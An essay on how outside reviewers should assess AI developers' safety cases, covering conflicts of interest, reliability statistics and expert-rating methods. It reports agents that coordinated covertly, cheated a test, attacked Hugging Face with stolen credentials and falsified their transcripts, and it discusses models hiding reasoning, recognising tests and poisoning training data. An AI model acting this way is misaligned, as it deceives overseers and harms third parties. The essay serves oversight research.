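A reviewer who owns shares in a developer loses money if an unfavourable finding delays a release and the share price falls. The reviewer can easily fix this by selling the shares or stepping aside, but an offer to buy the reviewer's whole organisation is harder to deal with. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Even after declining, an organisation that could one day sell itself to the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The main audience for Goodfire's assessment is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

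The hope of being invited back affects unpaid reviewers too. Wijk and colleagues knew during the Hugging Face investigation that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They say this influenced judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR's refusal of payment therefore solved only part of the problem.

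Anthropic has since created another such incentive. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that the company is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those at the upper levels see more and can publish without approval. SecureBio, at the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after that review.

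Reviewers who have kept some information confidential can reasonably be trusted with more. But SecureBio may want that greater access, and Anthropic will decide whether to grant it after reading SecureBio's review. Anthropic could avoid this conflict of interest by writing down in advance what earns a higher level of access, such as secure handling of confidential material, and stating that the review's findings will not affect the decision.

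Measures to protect trade secrets can also make reviewers more dependent on the developers they review. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. An organisation with only a handful of qualified staff could then have just one developer to work with, and could lose all of this work if the two fell out.

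Future employment is the hardest conflict to police, because nobody can see what job a reviewer hopes to have in two years. Financial auditing partly addresses this problem with a waiting period. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief financial officer worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. A review contract could similarly ban reviewers from discussing jobs with the developer during the review and from working for it for a year afterwards. These restrictions would deter some good reviewers, since AI companies are among the main employers in the field.

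Past careers and friendships also create ties. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with people at the companies. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met those they assess.

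Excluding everyone with any tie would leave almost no reviewers. A more practical rule is to exclude people with ties they could have avoided, such as shares, joint business and current job negotiations, and to require disclosure of former employers and friendships. Former employees of any single employer should not make up most of a panel, even if they have all disclosed the connection.

### Which expertise the panel needs

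A panel reviewing the virus test described earlier needs several kinds of expertise. A virologist who has done the laboratory work can say whether the questions cover the steps where amateurs fail. Someone who builds AI evaluations can judge whether the prompts and tools brought out the model's full ability, and a statistician can verify the scoring and the threshold. The panel also needs a biosecurity analyst who knows what real attackers can already do. A specialist in safety arguments, perhaps from nuclear power or aviation, can check whether the conclusion follows from the results.

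One person may cover two of these fields. Anthropic requires evaluators to understand how an evaluation can go wrong, for example when a model pretends to share its developer's aims. A virologist is unlikely to have this knowledge and will need help from the other members. But a virologist at a public institute probably has no shares in an AI company and no wish to work for one, so recruiting outside AI also makes the panel more independent.

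### How many reviewers to appoint

Two reviewers who read the same evidence often disagree, and an average over several reviewers is steadier than one opinion. The Spearman–Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, estimates how much steadier:

r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here r is the reliability of one reviewer, measured as the correlation between two reviewers' ratings over many claims, and k is the number of reviewers. The result, r_k, is the expected correlation between the average ratings of two panels of that size. If r is 0.3, r_k is 0.56 for three reviewers, 0.72 for six and 0.79 for nine. Going from three reviewers to six adds 0.16, while going from six to nine adds only 0.07 at about the same cost.

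To see where the formula comes from, suppose that 30% of the variation in a reviewer's ratings reflects real differences between the claims and 70% is error. If the reviewers' errors are independent, they partly cancel, and averaging over k reviewers divides the error variance by k. With six reviewers it falls from 0.70 to about 0.117, so real differences make up 0.30 out of 0.417, or 72%, of the variation in the averaged ratings.

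Reviewers who trained in the same place or worked for the same company do not make independent errors. Former colleagues may all trust a certain benchmark, or all underestimate what an amateur can do with a model's help. Averaging does not reduce a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose 0.20 of the 0.70 is error shared by all reviewers from one background. The table compares this invented case with independent errors.

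| Reviewers | Reliability if errors are independent | Reliability if all share one background | Reliability the formula would suggest from their agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The values in the last column are so high because the shared error makes the reviewers agree with one another. Their ratings correlate at 0.5 instead of 0.3, and anyone who puts 0.5 into the formula will conclude that six of them form an excellent panel. The ratings of a second panel from a different background, with its own shared error, would correlate with theirs at only 0.51.

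In this example, reliability cannot rise above 0.60 if all the reviewers share one background, however many the developer appoints. Six reviewers, two from each of three backgrounds, reach 0.67. A developer with the budget for six reviewers should therefore recruit from three backgrounds before it looks for a seventh reviewer.

The relevant number is how many people rate each claim. If only two members of a panel of six understand the biology, the biological claims have two informed ratings, and the formula gives 0.46. OpenAI's four assessors likewise do not form a panel of four, because each has its own assignment. For instance, Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers, while Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

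## Reading the evidence claim by claim

A long safety report can leave a good overall impression even if one of its claims has almost nothing behind it. Reviewers are less likely to miss this if they take the argument apart before they judge it:

1. Write out the argument as separate claims, each a sentence that could be true or false on its own.
2. Suppose that each claim in turn is false, and mark it if the conclusion no longer follows.
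3. List the evidence for every marked claim, and note whether the reviewers tested it themselves, saw the data or only have the developer's word.
4. Write down what finding would overturn the claim, preferably before looking at the results.

The developer in the virus example claims that its questions cover the difficult steps, that 90 is close to the best its model can do, and that a model below the virologists' average cannot meaningfully help a novice. The conclusion depends on all three claims unless the developer also has strong safeguards. Those could support the conclusion even if one of the claims failed, but the reviewers would have to examine them as well.

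*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter version of this procedure to Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind's first premise is that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) to cause such harm. Its second premise, based on tests, is that Gemini lacks at least one of these.

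The first premise turned out to be the weaker one, and no test result can make up for that weakness. DeepMind supported it by claiming that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph of analogy in the paper, with no examples and no formal threat modelling.

The reviewers then looked for counter-examples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after installing faulty code that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes. Each disaster took only a single change that ordinary controls let through, without any stealth. Both were accidents, and Knight's loss falls short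 of the $1 billion threshold for severe harm, which the reviewers set themselves because DeepMind's paper had not defined the term. Still, DeepMind claimed that something *cannot* happen, and the CrowdStrike case alone casts doubt on that.

The review took six people about one day a week for three months. Each first read the paper alone and noted concerns. Later, two of them took one branch of the argument each, listed every reason they could find why a step might fail, and criticised each other's lists. Two members also tried a formal method of weighing evidence, which they found useful as an exercise, though its output was not directly useful. Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind to specify what observed behaviour would make its argument invalid. This matters more than usual because developers are trying to improve many of the abilities whose absence the argument depends on.

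### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

Barrett and colleagues worked almost entirely from published documents. METR had far more access when it reviewed Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic argues that the risk of sabotage by this model is very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considers nine ways this could happen, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and makes three general claims that count against all of them.

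| Anthropic's claim | Main evidence | A finding that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Published tests, informal internal tests, similar weaknesses in earlier models | Opus 4 reliably completes long tasks with tools that someone would realistically use |
| 2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks | Continuity with earlier models, the limits in claim 1, three tests of sabotage skills | Opus 4 can act on a hidden aim without writing anything about it |
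| 3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that are stable across interactions | Alignment tests, monitoring, experience with earlier models | Opus 4 recognises alignment tests and behaves better in them |

METR asked Anthropic to make clearer which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which results would change the conclusion. The last column gives examples of such results. Anthropic does ask after each claim whether deliberate deception by the model could have distorted the evidence, which covers one important kind of failure.

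METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judges every major claim on three dimensions. "Analytical rigor" is whether the reasoning supports the claim and Anthropic is realistic about how strong that reasoning is. "Adequacy of information" is whether Anthropic explains the evidence clearly or leaves gaps it could easily fill. "Agreement" is whether METR believes the claim, given evidence from other sources as well.

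METR grades each problem by its effect on the report's key conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change it. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, but METR does not think it affects the conclusion. A critical issue probably does. On the first two dimensions, a claim with nothing worse than minor issues is "sufficient", one with a significant issue is "non-critical", and one with a critical issue is "critical". METR found no critical issues. Three of its rows, with the claims shortened, are:

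| Claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying Opus 4 contributes very little to catastrophic risk | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |
| On complex tasks, Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Poisoning of future models' training data contributes little risk | Sufficient | Non-critical | Agree |

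Anthropic can see from the separate columns what kind of repair each claim needs. On data poisoning, METR did not significantly disagree with the reasoning but could not tell how Anthropic had decided that the sabotage would be complex. The difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and current models might conceivably manage the sabotage if there were none. A few more facts could settle how complex it would be. On hidden reasoning, Anthropic had supplied enough information but drawn too strong an inference from it.

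Anthropic argued that to hide a deceptive motive, a model would have to devise a strategy without writing down any of its reasoning, and that Opus 4 seemed unlikely to manage this. METR replied that hiding a motive might not require a strategy. Training could make it a habit, much as a person can avoid a subject without planning to. Claim 2 covers only complex tasks, and keeping quiet about a goal may be a simple one.

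The same objection weakens claim 3. If Opus 4 can recognise a test without writing so, its good behaviour in alignment tests is weaker evidence. METR also rated this a significant issue, but still agreed with the overall conclusion because of its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4. Both reasons become weaker as models improve. Anthropic excluded its next models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, from the report's scope.

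The grades depend on the key conclusion, so they are a poor guide to whether a claim is safe to reuse elsewhere. A claim can be quite wrong and still avoid a critical grade if other evidence supports the conclusion. The grades are also not cumulative. Claim 1 drew four minor issues, including METR's objection that the model's weakness to jailbreaks has little to do with its competence, and was still rated "sufficient" on both dimensions.

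An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Some of these 12 are new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were gone, many because Anthropic revised its report. That is good for the report, but it makes the review harder to interpret, because METR grades the corrected text and gives only issue totals for the earlier one. Anthropic may have resolved an issue by producing new evidence or by softening a sentence. A published log of every issue and how it was resolved would let readers tell which.

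### The assurance checklist

Reviewers also depend on facts that no document mentions. If a report is silent about whether copies of a model share a hidden memory, perhaps they do not, or perhaps nobody thought to write it down. METR therefore sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of ten assumptions, and asked the company to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. METR had done something similar with OpenAI for GPT-5. In substance, the items included these:

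- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its measured ability in autonomous work or AI research.
- The model had no surprising features that METR did not know about, such as a scratchpad shared between many copies.
- The model had not received negative rewards for writing about scheming, deception or reward hacking in its chain of thought.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected this.
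- Anthropic had not withheld anything else that researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous abilities.

The last item covers facts that the reviewers would not think to ask about. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers, so readers know which questions METR asked but, with one exception, not what METR learned.

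The third item is the exception. If training penalises a model whenever its written reasoning reveals cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating and stop writing about it. A clean chain of thought is then weak evidence of good intentions. Anthropic's sabotage tests for claim 2 all monitored the model's reasoning in some form, so they depended on whether training had penalised it in this way.

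Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. In the final version, Anthropic acknowledges "some optimization pressure" that probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. METR cites this pressure in its objection to claim 2.

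The first answer seems to have been an honest mistake. The article *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* attributes the Opus 4 problem to unclear priorities within Anthropic about whether to avoid training against the chain of thought (CoT). A signed confirmation would not have helped, because the person signing would have believed the answer. METR's request for the underlying details exposed the error, and reviewers should make the same request for every answer on which a marked claim depends.

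They should also repeat it for each new model. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a later technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward process in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. One commenter pointed out that exposure does not prove that the reward depended on the reasoning. Another replied that an AI model scoring the work would naturally mark down a stated intention to cheat.

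According to the article, inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward process received would probably have caught the error. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include none is about 1 in 4,000. An earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. Finding a fault that rare requires searching where it is likely to occur.

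METR (2026) continued to ask Anthropic questions when it reviewed the company's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen and shared five passages that it had removed from the public version.

### What one staff interview can verify

METR wanted to compare the checklist answers with what Anthropic's employees believed. It asked to interview people who had not seen the company's answers, since anyone who had might repeat them. Anthropic invited volunteers with relevant knowledge and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had conducted one interview and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

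One interview can expose a false answer if most informed employees would recognise it as false and the interviewee is willing to say so. It is much less likely to expose something that only a few people know. If one relevant employee in five knows of a problem and would mention it, a single interview with a randomly chosen employee has a 20% chance of finding it, and ten interviews have an 89% chance. Volunteers are not a random sample, because someone with an awkward story may be especially keen to come forward or especially reluctant.

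More interviews do not solve the problem that arose with the training pressure, because an employee who shared the company's mistaken belief would have confirmed it in good faith. Reviewers can use interviews to check whether the company is candid about what its staff believe, but they need training records or data to check whether the staff are right. If they have time for only a few interviews, they should choose people by subject. The engineer who built the reward process is the person to ask about the chain of thought, but may know nothing about monitoring.

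### Finding what a model report leaves out

Most outside readers cannot send a company questions or interview its staff, but they can compare its published report with a list of what such a report should contain. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) did this for the chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a reporting standard whose lead author was McCaslin. STREAM appeared after the three reports, so the companies broke no commitment by omitting items on its list.

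STREAM has 28 criteria, covering details such as the number of questions, the exact model version and the performance of human experts. Some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. For 16 of the 23, at least one of the three companies gave at least part of the information for at least one test, and for eight, at least one company gave all of it. Reporting on individual tests was much less complete than these combined figures. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

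Each report omitted information that would change how a reader interprets the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, which shows progress but not whether its capabilities are worrying. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini outperformed the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. In one comparison, the experts had taken a harder version of the test, so Gemini's lead there may be exaggerated.

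OpenAI gave o3 a multiple-choice version of a virology test with one correct answer per question. o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. When the test's designers later required the models to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version probably hid the improvement because both models were near the highest score it could usefully measure.

Anthropic used 33 private questions about biological weapons and published no example, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. The two have very different implications for risk. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have to remove dangerous details from an example, or may fear that published questions will end up in training data. They think one edited question would still help a good deal.

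None of the companies met the remaining seven criteria for any test. The missing items include an example question, a full account of how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and the result that would have proved the company's conclusion wrong (step four of the procedure above). If a company has not decided what that result would be, reviewers should ask about it before they look at anything else.

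A STREAM score measures how well a company describes its tests, not how good the tests are. Reviewers with private access can start with the list and turn each blank into a question for the company, such as "Did the experts take the same version of the test as the model?"

### Evidence too large to read

Sometimes the developer supplies more evidence than the reviewers can read. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test in which an agent has to break in through a specified flaw. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 1,200 of them used it to look for ways to cheat. Around 700 joined the attack, mainly hoping to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

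Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens (roughly 750,000 words), a person reading full-time would need about 30 years to finish them.

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI added about 200 more when they asked for broader data. OpenAI had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that can miss agents whose part in it was less obvious. It supplied the full message board record late on the final day. The first draft stated that the investigators could not draw confident conclusions.

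On the second visit, they tested how much was missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for each message's author. The board and the transcripts are separate records, so a message whose author can't be found suggests a missing transcript. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the search found an author for only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages on the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

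OpenAI then invited the investigators back a third time and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI had used a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the search found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for another six. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their file accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone doesn't quite support that figure, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true gap of up to about 5%. They estimated that the file captured a bit over 90% of the activity, because many transcripts had small gaps.

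On the third visit, the investigators also discovered that some agents had found a way to falsify their own transcripts, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. They found falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they saw were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have published an account based on a minority of the activity and missed the falsification.

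### Using AI to read the transcripts

Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In each of twelve sweeps, agents searched all the transcripts for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans, then listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote summaries. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand but didn't have time to read much of the output from some sweeps.

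The AI readers made mistakes that people had to find. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In the first test for missing transcripts, the AI search traced three of the 15 messages about the attack, while a more careful search by OpenAI traced six. An early sweep for deception missed the falsified transcripts. A later sweep designed to find them missed a case involving the agent that had set up the message board.

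GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to favor the agents it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The AI reader failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reader, asked to check the first, suggested that it may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the plan.

A more serious objection is that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help investigate, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. The model had already cooperated with other agents in activity that it knew to be unwanted, and might do so again when reading their messages. Wijk and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They noticed no case of lying, but are not confident that they would have detected one.

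They answer that they could not have done a similar investigation in the available time without AI. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and they are less sure of their account than they would be for a simpler incident. Given the 30 years of reading, their answer is a good defence of using AI, but a weaker defence of relying so heavily on this particular model, or of the six days. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

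The objection affects some findings more than others. Findings that something happened, such as an agent stealing credentials, are fairly safe once a person has read the relevant passage in the transcript. Findings that something did not happen, such as that no agent managed to erase its past actions, depend on how much the AI reader misses, because nobody can check them without repeating the whole search.

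Reviewers can measure how reliably an AI reader finds misconduct by hiding known examples among the transcripts and counting how many it finds. They can also give part of the file to a model from another developer and compare the results. In 2025, METR similarly suggested that Anthropic test its automated monitors on incidents that people had already identified. Wijk and colleagues ran this kind of check on their timeline, hiding about 139,000 known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours, with large errors mostly where few known times were available. With a similar figure for each sweep, readers could have judged how much weight to give its failure to find something.

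## Rating the claims and combining the ratings

Two reviewers who have the same opinion of a claim may describe it differently, one calling it "mostly fine" and the other saying it "needs work". A rating scale makes their opinions comparable if all the reviewers use it to answer the same question.

### Building the scale

A suitable question for a methodology review is "How well does the evidence in the file support this claim?" It separates the argument from the reviewer's other beliefs. Otherwise, a reviewer who is sure for unrelated reasons that a model is harmless could give a weak argument a high rating. METR likewise rated its own agreement separately when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report.

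Each level of the rating scale needs a written description, preferably with a version specific to the claim being rated. The table gives such descriptions for the invented virus test, on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Rating | General meaning | The claim that the questions cover the steps where amateurs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The evidence does not support the claim, or a known fault defeats it | At least one of these steps has no question |
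| 4–6 | The evidence supports part of the claim, but a gap that the reviewer can name might overturn it | Every step has a question, but some only test whether the model remembers facts |
| 7–9 | The evidence supports the claim, and the remaining gaps are unlikely to overturn it | Every step has questions that require practical guidance, and laboratory virologists have checked them |

The descriptions in the last column refer to things a reviewer can find in the file. Words such as "strong" and "adequate" let each reviewer set their own standard, which is how the evaluators in the European health call came to use "serious" and "significant" weaknesses interchangeably. An easy precaution is to have two people separately rate a few claims from an old review, then rewrite any description they understood differently.

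Reviewers should score their confidence separately from their rating of a claim, because two reviewers may both give a claim a 5, one after checking the data and finding a real gap, and the other after failing to follow the statistics. The panel should not move low-confidence ratings towards the middle, because a reviewer who gives a 2 with low confidence suspects a problem that somebody should check.

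The scale also needs a "cannot judge" option. In the RAND/UCLA method, a medical rating procedure described below, a 5 can mean either that harms and benefits are about equal or that the rater cannot decide. This ambiguity is tolerable if raters are rarely undecided, but a safety panel includes specialists from different fields, who will often lack the expertise to judge a particular claim.

It is best to give reviewers two ways to decline to rate a claim. If a reviewer chooses "Outside my expertise", the panel leaves them out of the count for that claim, and the report should give the number who remain. "The file lacks the evidence" is a finding about the developer's argument. The panel should ask for the missing material and, if it doesn't arrive, should not list the claim as supported.

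### Why individual ratings come first

Each reviewer sends the coordinator a rating, a confidence score and a one-sentence explanation for every claim, and no reviewer sees the others' answers until everyone has submitted. The panel needs these independent answers to estimate its reliability, and it can't recover them once reviewers have talked. Collecting ratings before discussion also records minority views before their holders face social pressure to drop them, and lets an observer see which ratings the discussion changed.

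The coordinator should keep the original ratings even if everyone later revises them. If a panel publishes only its final scores, a reader can't tell whether all nine members agreed from the start or five persuaded the other four.

### Delphi, RAND/UCLA and IDEA

Three established methods organise these steps. All of them come from outside AI.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the early 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early use. Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to reduce American arms production by a given amount. They answered five questionnaires, about a week apart, without discussing the question with one another.

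In a Delphi study, a coordinator sends the question to each expert, who answers privately and gives reasons. The coordinator returns an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again. This continues until the answers stop changing much or the study reaches a fixed number of rounds. The result is a statistic, usually the median of the last round. Anonymity helps a reviewer who would rather not contradict a famous colleague or annoy a developer. However, the experts cannot question each other directly, and the coordinator can lose a good objection by summarising it badly.

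RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method to determine when a medical procedure is worth doing. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) sets out these steps:

1. The organisers review the research and write a list of specific cases, with definitions of the terms.
2. The panel members, often nine, rate each case alone on a scale from 1 to 9. At 1 the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and at 9 the reverse.
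3. Each member receives a sheet with his or her own ratings and the anonymous distribution of everyone's.
4. The panel meets, and a moderator concentrates the discussion on the cases that divided the members. They can also rewrite unclear definitions.
5. Each member rates every case again, alone. The moderator does not press them to agree.
6. The organisers classify each case. A median of 7 to 9 without disagreement makes the procedure "appropriate", and a median of 1 to 3 without disagreement makes it "inappropriate". Everything else is "uncertain", including any case with disagreement.

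For a safety review, "supported" and "unsupported" can replace the first two terms.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is designed for questions with a numerical answer. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) explain it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol*. The experts first investigate the question and make private estimates. They then see one another's anonymous figures, discuss why they differ, and make second private estimates, which the organisers combine.

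For a quantity, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the confidence that the truth lies between the first two. Since experts choose different confidence levels, the organisers stretch or shrink each interval to a common level, often 80%:

adjusted low = best − (best − low) × 80 / confidence

adjusted high = best + (high − best) × 80 / confidence

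Suppose a reviewer estimates how many of 100 novices could complete a laboratory procedure with a model's help. The reviewer's best guess is 20, and they are 60% confident that the number is between 10 and 40. The adjusted range is about 7 to 47. The organisers can then average the lows, best guesses and highs across the panel.

RAND/UCLA fits most of a methodology review because reviewers rate specific statements, discuss them and rate them again. IDEA suits claims that contain a number, such as how much help a novice would get. Delphi is useful if the reviewers can't meet or need to stay anonymous to each other. In all three methods, each reviewer gives a usable rating before any contact with the others.

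### When nine reviewers disagree

The RAND/UCLA manual offers two tests of disagreement. Under the simpler one, a panel of nine disagrees if at least three members give a rating of 1 to 3 and at least three give 7 to 9.

The other test works for panels of any size. It takes the interpercentile range (IPR), which is the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, and compares it with a threshold called the IPRAS, the interpercentile range adjusted for symmetry:

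IPRAS = 2.35 + 1.5 × AI

AI here is the asymmetry index, the distance between 5 (the middle of the scale) and the midpoint of the two percentiles. The panel disagrees if the IPR is larger than the IPRAS. With this adjustment, ratings near one end of the scale have to be more spread out to count as disagreement, because a panel whose ratings range from 6 to 9 is less divided than one whose ratings range from 3 to 6.

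With nine ratings in order, a common percentile rule picks the third as the 30th percentile and the seventh as the 70th.

| Ratings | Median | 30th and 70th percentiles | IPR | IPRAS | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7 | 6 and 7 | 1 | 4.6 | No disagreement: supported |
| 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 6 | 3 and 7 | 4 | 2.35 | Disagreement: uncertain |
| 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7 | 3 and 7 | 4 | 2.35 | Disagreement: uncertain |

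In the first row, the midpoint of the percentiles is 6.5, so the asymmetry index is 1.5 and the threshold is 2.35 + 2.25 = 4.6. The panel passes the claim easily, although two reviewers think it fails. The second row shows a genuine split, but its median of 6 would have made the claim uncertain anyway. The third row differs from the first in a single rating, a 3 instead of a 6, which changes the claim from supported to uncertain.

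The percentile rule can also change the result. Excel's standard percentile function interpolates between ratings, so it puts the 30th percentile in the third row at 4.6. The IPR is then 2.4, which is below the threshold of 3.55, so the ratings no longer qualify as disagreement. Counting the high and low ratings still shows disagreement. A panel should write down its percentile rule in advance or, if it has nine members, use the count.

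A finding of "no disagreement" thus doesn't mean that the panel agreed. The manual has a stricter category, "agreement", which for a nine-member panel allows at most two ratings outside the three-point band containing the median. The first panel doesn't meet that standard, because three of its ratings (2, 3 and 6) fall outside the band from 7 to 9. The claim still passes because the classification requires only the absence of disagreement.

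This compromise is reasonable in medicine because doctors need usable advice about hundreds of cases and can still depart from it for a particular patient. A developer, by contrast, can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. The two dissenters on the virus claim may be the only members who have done the laboratory work, in which case the other seven ratings are weak evidence. A safety panel can use the RAND/UCLA classification, but it should publish the whole distribution of ratings and require a written answer to every rating of 3 or lower.

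### Mean, median, past accuracy and the blocking objection

The first set of ratings gives a different result under each of the common rules.

| Rule | Result for 2, 3, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 |
|---|---|
| Mean | 6.1, in the uncertain band |
| Median | 7, in the supported band |
| Mean with double weight for the two lowest raters, on the assumption that they have the best record | 5.5, in the uncertain band |
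| Any rating of 3 or lower blocks approval | Blocked |

The mean uses every rating, so the two dissenters pull it down. But taking a mean assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 7 to 8, which written descriptions do not guarantee. It also gives reviewers a reason to exaggerate, since one who privately thinks a claim deserves a 6 can lower the mean by more than half a point by writing 1.

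The median removes most of this incentive, but it doesn't reflect how strongly the minority objects. Five ratings of 7 and four of 1 have a median of 7. The disagreement test flags that case because four members are in the lowest band. It doesn't flag one or two dissenters, so a panel that relies on the median and the test can miss an objection that only a specialist would make.

Weighting experts by past accuracy might solve this problem. In the best-known version, Roger Cooke's classical model, experts also answer questions whose answers the organisers already know, and the judgements of those who do well get more weight. AI evaluation can supply some such questions. For example, an organiser could have shown reviewers METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 and asked whether checking the runs for cheating would lower it by more than a third.

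Calibration questions are mostly about test scores, and a reviewer who predicts scores well may still be bad at judging whether a low score means that novices get no help from the model. Claims about catastrophes can rarely be checked, and any answer comes too late. With only ten or so questions, luck will also account for much of the difference between reviewers. Weighting reviewers equally is a safer default until panels have a longer record.

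A blocking rule lets a single serious objection prevent approval. Suppose that only one of nine reviewers has the knowledge to see a fatal flaw, and spots it 80% of the time. A blocking rule then stops the claim 80% of the time, whereas using the median rating would almost never stop it. But a blocking rule also stops sound claims. If each of the nine reviewers wrongly raises a serious objection to a sound claim 5% of the time, independently, at least one will block that claim 37% of the time. An argument with 20 sound claims would almost never be approved.

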